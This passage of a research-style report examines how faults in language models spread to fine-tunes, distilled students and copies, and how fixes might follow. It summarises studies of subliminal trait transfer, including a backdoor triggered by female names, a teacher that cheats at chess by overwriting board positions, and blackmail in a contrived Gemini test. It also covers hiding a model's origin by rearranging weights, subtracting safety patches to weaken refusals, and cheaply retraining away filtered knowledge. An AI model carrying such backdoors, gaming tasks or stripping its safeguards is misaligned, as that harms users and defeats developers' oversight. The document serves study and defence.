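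Other weight comparisons have done equally well on small samples. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models, including pairs in which one model had been fine-tuned at length. Some older methods are less reliable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that several partly measure whether two models learned from similar text, so they can mistake unrelated models for relatives and miss real descendants.

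Weight comparison fails in some predictable cases. Bin Adil and Aamir's program found no match for SOLAR-10.7B because SOLAR's makers had enlarged the parent model from 32 layers to 48. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing what it does, which defeats most of the program's measurements. Weight comparison cannot link a distilled student to its teacher, because the two share no weights.

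The tests are also small compared with the number of models to be checked. Finding no false matches in 107 comparisons is consistent with a true false-match rate of almost 3%. Across 2.9 million models, that rate would produce about 80,000 false matches, although most of those models would be easier to rule out than the ones in the test. False matches can do damage. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused the Chinese company Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, based on a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of their weights. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web before any neutral party could repeat it.

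An investigator who can't get a model's weights can still test whether it descends from another model by comparing their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspected parent and child the same random snippets of text and count how often both choose the same next word. They avoid snippets such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. They then compare the child with several unrelated models. If it agrees with the suspected parent on 60% of snippets and with none of the others on more than 35%, it is probably a descendant.

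On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches this method reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true descendants. All of these models had 4 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The method can miss a heavily fine-tuned descendant, and it may wrongly match two models that learned from similar text. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the descendant's maker is not trying to fool the test, and *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for a more recent method.

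Neither approach can find a descendant that a company runs only on its private network. A match proves ancestry but not that the fault remains, so somebody would still have to ask the discharge-letter model about the drug.

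## Do models trained on another model's outputs inherit its faults?

The software firm that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to write discharge letters could instead have used gpt-oss-120b to generate several hundred thousand letters, then trained another company's small model on them. The small model would contain none of OpenAI's weights, but it would probably still give the wrong dose.

To distil a model like this, the firm sends the teacher prompts, such as invented case notes. It saves each answer with its prompt and usually throws out answers that are cut off or plainly bad. Then it fine-tunes the student to give the saved answer to each prompt. If the teacher wrote "5 mg" for a patient who needs 0.5 mg, the student learns to write "5 mg" too.

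A firm that runs the teacher itself can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every candidate word, as well as on the text. For example, the teacher may have given "5" a probability of 60% and "0.5" a probability of 30%, and the student can learn to match both figures. The student then learns something even from answers the teacher never wrote.

Once training ends, the teacher, the saved letters and the student are separate files, so if OpenAI corrects the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, the other two don't change. The firm would have to replace the faulty letters and retrain the student on the new ones. If it repairs only the student and keeps the old letters, the wrong dose may come back in the next model it trains on them. Saved answers can also remain usable after a hosted teacher is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o after about four days, but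 a company that had saved its answers could still train on them now.

Developers reuse their own models' answers too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies that run a model on problems with checkable solutions, keep the successful answers or reasoning, and mix them into the training data for later models. A fault could pass to the next generation this way without anyone choosing it. Checking the solutions should remove most wrong answers, but a correct solution written in a flattering tone would still pass.

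### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released six distilled students along with its R1 model in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made them by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. The students range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for R1.

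Each student is a Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's outputs, so it could have inherited faults from its base model or from R1. If DeepSeek retrained R1 to remove a fault, all six students would keep it, so researchers who wanted safer models had to deal with the students separately. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes making safety-enhanced versions of R1 and its students, which are new models with names ending in "Safe".

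The two papers list different parent models for the students. DeepSeek lists the base version of the Qwen or Llama parent for five of the six, while the safety paper lists versions already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek is the better authority on its own models, but the mismatch shows how easily a model's ancestry can be confused, even when the model is well known.

### Faults that appear in the answers

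A wrong dose is visible in the training data, so anyone who knows about it can search the saved letters for the drug's name and delete or correct what they find. Deleting seems to work badly for broader habits.

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied two faults in Gemini: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been trained as an assistant, using 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. When another Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model had both faults. When the answers came from Olmo's training data, where QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written them, the faults largely disappeared. The prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have made the difference.

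The team then tried to remove the faults more selectively. For 734 of the prompts, one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts with answers from the other set removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts that had led to role play. The researchers don't know why deletion fails. The remaining answers may contain milder versions of the fault that a filter can't detect, or they may train the student model to act like a particular sort of assistant, including faults that the answers themselves don't show.

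For the discharge letters, this suggests correcting faulty examples instead of deleting them. Deletion might be enough for one wrong dose, since other letters are unlikely to hint at it. A developer also has to know where to look, and few people would have thought to look for blackmail in role play.

### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

Both repairs depend on the fault having some visible connection to the data. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data with no such connection, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026.

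In one version of their main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that made owls its favourite animal. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. They also trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

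Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time when asked for its own, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

A second experiment used a misaligned teacher, a model disposed to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

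Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how this kind of transfer grows with the amount of data. They used a system prompt to instruct the teacher model to be evil, and trained the student models only on numbers it generated. They asked each student 300 questions, and both AI models and people judged the answers.

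| Student's training data | Unsafe answers, AI judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control: numbers from an ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked how to make a quick buck, the control student model suggested selling unused items online, while the student trained on the most data suggested scamming people. Yet the latter's tendency to open with a refusal when given a plainly harmful request barely changed. A company would have missed the problem if it had tested only for refusals, or if it had tested a small pilot version before training on the full data.

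### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, if a student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher (as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

Call the shared starting weights θ₀. The teacher's training moves them a small distance ε in the direction d that strengthens its love of owls fastest, so its new weights are θ₀ + εd. This also changes its answers to number prompts slightly, by about εJd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate of α, its weights move by

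s = αε JᵀJd

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

s · d = αε ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change affected its number outputs at all, the student moves at least partly in direction d, and its preference for owls grows too. The calculation holds even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls.

The argument fails if the student started from different weights than the teacher. Most of the gap between their outputs then comes from other differences between the models, and weights at the same position in each may have unrelated functions. The student's step could therefore go in any direction relative to d.

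The result covers one very small training step on the teacher's exact outputs. In practice, student models train for many steps, often only on words sampled from those outputs. The result therefore shows that transfer can happen but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works largely like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations. This slightly changes the number sequences the model writes, and a student trained to imitate them learns a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the sequences, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Steering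 a Qwen model with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change its favourite animal, and those preferences didn't transfer either.

The same account helps explain why it matters that teacher and student share a model, because a vector's effect on number sequences depends on accidental features of the model. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

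### How reliable is the effect?

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, could not repeat the original experiment on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service for it was no longer available. They used open-weight models and confirmed the main finding, but with large differences between models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump named Trump about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the teacher's animal.

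Inspecting the data would not have helped much. A statistical classifier scored 0.53 at separating the teachers' numbers from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.50.

The same training data can also pass a trait strongly to one student and barely to another, depending on how each is trained. Many developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which allows each block of weights to change in only a few directions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the effect also occurs without LoRA. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student that could change all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one with the most restricted adapter named them 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences,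 both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Feng and colleagues suspect that a restricted student can't memorise the examples one by one, so it learns a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as loving cats.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more complicated than a favourite animal. They steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess in ways such as overwriting the position of the pieces. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. A backdoor that made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name also transferred in part. The student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names.

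In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words. This may matter for backdoors, because *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a backdoor that triggers refusals passed weakly or not at all through the teacher's text, but substantially through its probabilities. A provider that gives customers only text, whatever its reason, probably prevents some hidden transfer.

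Tang and colleagues tested how much two models must have in common, using small models that differ in known ways. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
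| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer happened in every row, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the effect was usually tiny without one. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Dong and colleagues got a clearer result with a different trait. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, then trained a Gemma student on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, with all such names removed. When asked which model it was, the student ranked GPT first.

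Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a risk for developers who distil a model into another copy of the same base. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, so those models are more likely to pick up R1's faults through ordinary imitation. The Google DeepMind team also thought subliminal learning was an unlikely cause of Gemini's faults, because the teacher and student had different starting weights. That argument is good but not conclusive, because these experiments found small effects between different models.

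### Students the developer does not know about

A company that distils its own model knows which student models it has made, but it may never find out which models outsiders have trained on answers collected from its hosted model.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. That is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, though some of the exchanges may not have become training data.

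In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running what it called the largest known distillation campaign against it, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

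China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June. The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method, and objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. But Anthropic holds the records that would show who was behind those accounts, so outsiders have to take much of its case on trust. EconoTimes adds that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI companies rely on distillation overall.

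If the allegations are true, some widely used models may contain faults inherited from Claude that Anthropic has since corrected. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open weights, so those faults could also have spread to downloaded copies and derivatives. Anthropic can stop the collection of new answers by closing the accounts, but the saved answers remain in use.

Identifying the students is hard too. A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence. In Dong and colleagues' study, a Gemma student said it was GPT, although no GPT model had taught it. Suppose Anthropic found that an old version of Claude had given a wrong drug dose. It could tell its own customers, but it would not know which other companies had the faulty answers in their training data, and a company that had collected them through false accounts would be unlikely to come forward.

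## Can a fix be transferred to copies and descendants?

Suppose OpenAI has trained the wrong dose out of gpt-oss-120b. The software firm that built its discharge-letter model on the old version could start again from the corrected one, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, and it may no longer have the training examples. It would be much easier to copy the fix from the corrected model into the discharge-letter model.

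Someone with a quantized copy doesn't need this shortcut, since they can quantize the corrected model and delete the old file. The shortcut matters for fine-tuned and merged models because their owners want to keep what those models have learned.

### Adding a weight difference

The firm would add the weight difference between OpenAI's two models to its own model, the child:

patched child = child + k × (fixed base − original base)

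The number k sets the strength of the patch. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original base, 0.42 in the fixed base and 0.56 in the child. OpenAI's fix lowered it by 0.08, so the patched child has 0.48 with k = 1 and 0.52 with k = 0.5. The firm's own training had raised this weight by 0.06, and that increase remains at k = 1, because 0.48 is 0.06 above the fixed base. A computer can do this for every weight in a large model without any training examples.

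With k = 1, the formula equals fixed base + (child − original base). Patching the child therefore gives exactly the same weights as moving the child's fine-tuning onto the fixed base, so results from experiments on either method apply to both.

The patch can always be added to the child's weights, but it may not correct the child's behaviour, because behaviour depends on how weights act together. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and gives the wrong dose whenever w₁ × w₂ is more than 0.8. In the base model both weights are 1, so the fault appears. OpenAI repairs it by subtracting 0.4 from w₁, which lowers the product to 0.6. But fine-tuning has moved the child's weights to 1.1 and 1.5. With the same patch, the child's product is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so it still gives the wrong dose.

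The firm could try a stronger patch. At k = 1.5, the child's first weight falls to 0.5 and the product to 0.75, which removes the fault. But in a real model, k = 1.5 also moves every other weight in the patch 50% further than OpenAI tested, and the discharge letters may get worse. The firm can only find a good value of k by testing.

### Moving changes between versions

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%, and a random weight change of the same size had no effect.

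That experiment added the difference back to the model it came from. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved differences between versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama model. They took the weight changes that turned the raw Llama 3.1 into an assistant and added them to the raw Llama 3.0. Programmers call bringing improvements from a newer version to an older one backporting. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.1% of Meta's own Llama 3.0 assistant. On hard science questions, the modified model scored 25.9%, below the 31.5% of Meta's assistant.

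Another of their experiments is closer to the discharge-letter case. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 assistant on Turkish, then moved that training onto the Llama 3.1 assistant, which is equivalent to applying all of Meta's changes between the two versions to the Turkish model. The Turkish model scored 43.2% on a Turkish knowledge test both before and after the upgrade, while Llama 3.1 without the Turkish training scored 27.7%. Models fine-tuned on Malagasy and Sinhala improved by 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points after the same upgrade. The researchers didn't check whether the upgrade fixed any of Llama 3.0's faults.

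The transfer can also fail badly. Lin and colleagues treated five published checkpoints from OLMo 2's training as separate versions. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on the maths problems. Adding the weight changes from maths training on the preceding checkpoint raised its score to 77.1%, slightly higher than training the last checkpoint directly. Adding the changes from a much earlier checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%.

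*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) also found that adapters moved directly onto an updated base model worked poorly. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports a large performance gap between transferring a fine-tune and fine-tuning the target model directly. A new release can change a model far more than a repair to one drug's dose would, so a narrow fix may transfer more easily than these results suggest. This is a guess, because most of this research measures general skills or refusals.

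The work closest to factual correction is probably *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which includes experiments on false facts. Its method is to train a model on synthetic documents before it becomes an assistant, then add the resulting change to the finished assistant. A developer could make a correction early in a model's development and apply it to later checkpoints in the same way.

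### One safety patch for many derivatives

A developer usually can't inspect every derivative of a base model before publishing a patch. Several teams have therefore tried to make one patch per base model that restores refusals in any of its derivatives.

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) presents RESTA, one version of such a patch. To make it, a developer trains a safe model to misbehave and subtracts the unsafe weights from the safe ones. Adding the difference to another model has a similar effect to safety training. The paper tests RESTA on models fine-tuned for code, maths, and following instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi. RESTA cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned through small adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models with all their weights fine-tuned. *EnchTable* (2025) takes a similar approach but scales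 the patch to limit its interference with the task the model was fine-tuned for.

These patches have the same problem with k as the two-weight model. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that uses one value of k for all the fine-tunes it hosts for many customers. One customer had trained its model on harmful answers and another on summaries of conversations. Strengthening RESTA's patch raised the first model's rate of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but lowered the second model's summarising score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

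Their own method prepares the patch for children that have drifted in different ways. It fine-tunes a copy of the base in small steps on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. After each step, it adjusts the patch so that the damaged copy refuses harmful requests again and still does its ordinary work. The finished patch has therefore been adjusted on many versions of the weights, which in the two-weight model would be like trying a repair at (1, 1), (1.1, 1.5) and several points between.

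Li and colleagues tested the patch on fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the customer's data was entirely harmful, the patched models gave safe answers every time. When the data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, at least 94% of answers were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched model's. The safety test used plainly harmful requests, so a patch that also made the models refuse harmless medical questions could have scored just as well. The researchers left finer judgments about what to refuse for later work.

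Adding this patch takes about half a second per model and doesn't require the customer's data. A provider could therefore patch every fine-tune it hosts without waiting for customers to install it, but it would be changing weights that customers had tested and expected to stay the same.

Han and Takahashi tried patches on public derivatives. Their patch comes from the activations of a single safe model. They run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that roughly marks a request as harmful. They then change each chosen block of weights W by

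ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

which strengthens the part of the block's output that points along v. The number λ plays the same role as k. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics processor, and the patch then fits every derivative with the same layout.

They compared it with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs. The table gives average changes in percentage points. A negative number in the fourth column means the patched models refused more harmless requests.

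| Patch | Models tested | Safety on harmful requests | Acceptance of harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi's | 8 Llama, 1 billion weights | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | The same 8 | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | The same 8 | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| Han and Takahashi's | 4 Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Han and Takahashi's | 4 Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
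| Han and Takahashi's | 4 Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Han and Takahashi's patch raised the average safety of the small Llama models above that of the original assistant. But three of the eight models became slightly worse overall, including one fine-tuned for programming. When the researchers recomputed the direction for one of the three with a different set of harmless prompts, its overall loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. The side effects on the 27-billion-weight models are more worrying because companies are more likely to use models of that size for serious work.

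Small differences in the table mean little. Three AI judges scored the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss.

Anyone who has one of these patches can also subtract it to weaken a model's refusals, so Han and Takahashi want to control who gets theirs and to release them in stages. A developer of open weights can't control an ordinary fix this way, because once it has published both the faulty and the corrected model, anyone can compute the difference and try to subtract it from a later derivative.

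### Why the architecture has to match

A weight difference holds one change for each weight in the model, so adding it to another model makes sense only if that model's weights are arranged the same way. This is why Ilharco and colleagues limit their method to models with the same architecture. If the base has 32 layers and the child has 48, the difference contains nothing for 16 of the child's layers. If the child's layers are a different width, its weight matrices have different shapes, and the difference can't be added to them.

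*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last layer of the shallower one until both have the same number of layers. That makes it possible to add the patch, but a patch made for layer 20 may then end up in a layer that does a different job. The same problem can occur between two models with identical shapes if they started training from different random weights.

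This excludes most distilled students. DeepSeek's R1 is far larger than any of its six students, so a weight difference from R1 can't be applied to their weights. The makers of such students need a fix that doesn't depend on how the weights are laid out.

### Prompts, filters and retraining

A revised system prompt is the easiest fix to pass on. OpenAI could publish one sentence giving the correct dose, and the software firm could paste it into its product's system prompt that afternoon. The sentence would work just as well for a firm using a distilled student model, provided the model followed the instruction.

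A short instruction does much less to change broader habits. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) gave several models a one-line instruction such as "Generate safe responses" and found small improvements at best in toxicity, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. A learned prefix worked much better. It takes up the space of 50 words at the start of the prompt, but it consists of numbers set during training, which need not correspond to real words. The developer trains the prefix on a safer model's answers and sends it to customers as a very small file.

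On Llama 2 7B, the prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a fine-tuned adapter with about 200 times as many trained parameters. Unlike an English prompt, the prefix fits only models whose word vectors are the same length as its own. Arif and colleagues trained each prefix for the model that would use it. These results don't show how the prefix would affect models fine-tuned from that one.

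Prefixes also combine badly. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, Llama 2's toxic rate was 100% without a prefix and 43% with one trained against toxicity. Averaging that prefix with another trained against gender bias brought the rate back to 100%. Placing a second prefix after the first gave 83%, although the paper's conclusion presents this as a simple way to combine fixes. Training one prefix on both problems in turn was the best compromise, at 58%. A developer that found a new fault every month would therefore have to keep retraining the prefix.

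Weight differences may combine better. When Ilharco and colleagues added them in pairs to an image classifier, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight differences, it kept 91.2%. However, classifying pictures is a much narrower job than writing discharge letters.

A filter is even more portable than a prompt, because it works on text and doesn't change the model. For the wrong dose, it could be an ordinary program that checks the dose in every letter mentioning the drug against a table of safe doses and holds back any letter that doesn't match. Harmful requests need a more flexible filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion weights that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A company running a 1-billion-weight model on a laptop might not want a filter eight times as large. A filter helps a hospital that wants to avoid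 mistakes, but it doesn't stop a holder from switching it off.

The last option is to repeat the corrective training on the descendant. The developer publishes its training examples, and each holder fine-tunes their own model on them. This works across architectures because the examples are text, and it responds to the errors the descendant makes. In the two-weight model, training would keep lowering the product until it fell below 0.8, wherever the weights had started. But every holder needs hardware, some skill and time to test the result.

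*Safety at One Shot* (2026) tries to reduce the work of repairing a damaged model by retraining it on a single safety example. When Li and colleagues tested this method, its success depended heavily on the damage. It restored safe answers completely in a Llama model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, but only to 67% and 13% in models fine-tuned on two larger harmful datasets. On Qwen, its best result was 53%.

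A holder can also combine a patch with retraining, which can help even when the patch fails by itself. The OLMo model that scored 19.6% after receiving a difference from a distant checkpoint reached 78.6% after further fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% for the same fine-tuning without the patch.

### How would a holder learn about a fault?

Makers of ordinary software have spent decades working out how to get fixes to users. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small record-keeping program included in thousands of larger products. CVE, a public register of software flaws, listed it as CVE-2021-44228 so everyone could refer to the same problem. Companies with a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, could search it for the affected versions of Log4j. They then installed a repaired version. Phones and web browsers install many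 updates automatically.

CVE also lists flaws in the programs that run AI models, such as PyTorch. A model's behaviour is harder to catalogue, because the wrong dose might appear in one answer out of ten, or only when the question is in French. A company can check a version number to see whether it has the faulty Log4j, but the software firm can't use one to find out whether fine-tuning has changed how its model answers questions about the drug.

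A useful notice would therefore have to include a test. *PatchBench* (2026), which evaluates repairs to a model's activations, suggests what the test might contain. It uses 400 jailbreak failures, each checked by hand to confirm that the model really produced it, since a model that already refuses needs no repair. It then tests whether a repair also covers paraphrases, changes of format and other languages, and whether it leaves responses to similar but harmless prompts unchanged. For the discharge-letter model, that would mean asking about the drug in several ways, then about other drugs with similar names.

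CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials (lists of a program's components), added ways to describe AI models in 2023 and 2024. Somebody still has to fill in those descriptions, and most models on Hugging Face don't even list a parent. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) points out that a program can load a model with a single line of code, which doesn't immediately show the model's learned behaviour. A list compiled by scanning the code might include the name "discharge-letters-v2" but not its parent, gpt-oss-120b.

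A model's name may not identify a single set of weights. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language models and found that about a third had changes to their model files, with an average of 12 changes each. Many of these changes created a new version without labelling it as one. If OpenAI warned people about a model that had changed 12 times under one name, those people would need to know which revision they had downloaded, and some would have kept only the file, with no record of the revision.

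Koohjani and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, cite the same research as showing that 40.87% of weight-file updates did not show up in the model's name. They seem to have misread the figure, which in the original study is the share of all file changes that affected model files.

### Do holders install updates?

There is little direct evidence on how long software projects keep the models they use or how often they update them. Koohjani and Costa set out a plan to measure both in 790 popular open-source projects by examining every code change between July 2022 and December 2024, but their paper has no results. Even a complete study would miss some updates, because a program that loads a model by name can receive new weights without any change to its code. It would also miss companies that run models privately.

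People choosing a model seem to move on quickly, which should help a corrected version spread. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models dropped out of the top 1,000 between one snapshot of the site and the next. The equivalent list on npm, where programmers get JavaScript components, changed little. But some older models persist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained a popular download long after its successors came out. Download counts also don't show how many people still use a model they installed earlier, such as a hospital that installed one two years ago and never replaced it.

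The best measurements come from hosted models, where users eventually have to switch. Most of the projects that Kim studied replaced a retired model only after it had stopped working, though a notice period about 2.7 times as long cut the odds of this by roughly three quarters. A developer of open weights can announce a fix as early as it likes, but it can't set a date on which the old copies stop working. If so many projects wait until their model is gone, people whose downloaded model still runs will probably be slower to replace it.

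## Can safeguards built in before release replace later correction?

Holders of an open-weight model may never install a fix, so its developer can try to publish a model that won't need one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend doing most of the safety work before release. They argue that a holder can switch off a filter and often train away a model's refusals, but can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

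### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested built-in safeguards by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train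 the model.

Each model learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general knowledge but did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't teach them the biology either, although it quickly disabled the best of the added safeguards. A software firm that fine-tuned a filtered model to write discharge letters would therefore be unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

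However, the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine could look up much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the passage without the model. Experts search better than novices, though. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that has learned a subject is also better at finding information on it than one that hasn't.

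### How long does the ignorance last?

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of what each model read in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, since anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

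That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The researchers suspect that finding the data would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out proteins from viruses. The larger the model, the more this weakened its ability to predict viral proteins, while predictions for other proteins barely changed. Yet fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored that ability for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The sequences came from a public database, so anyone could collect them again.

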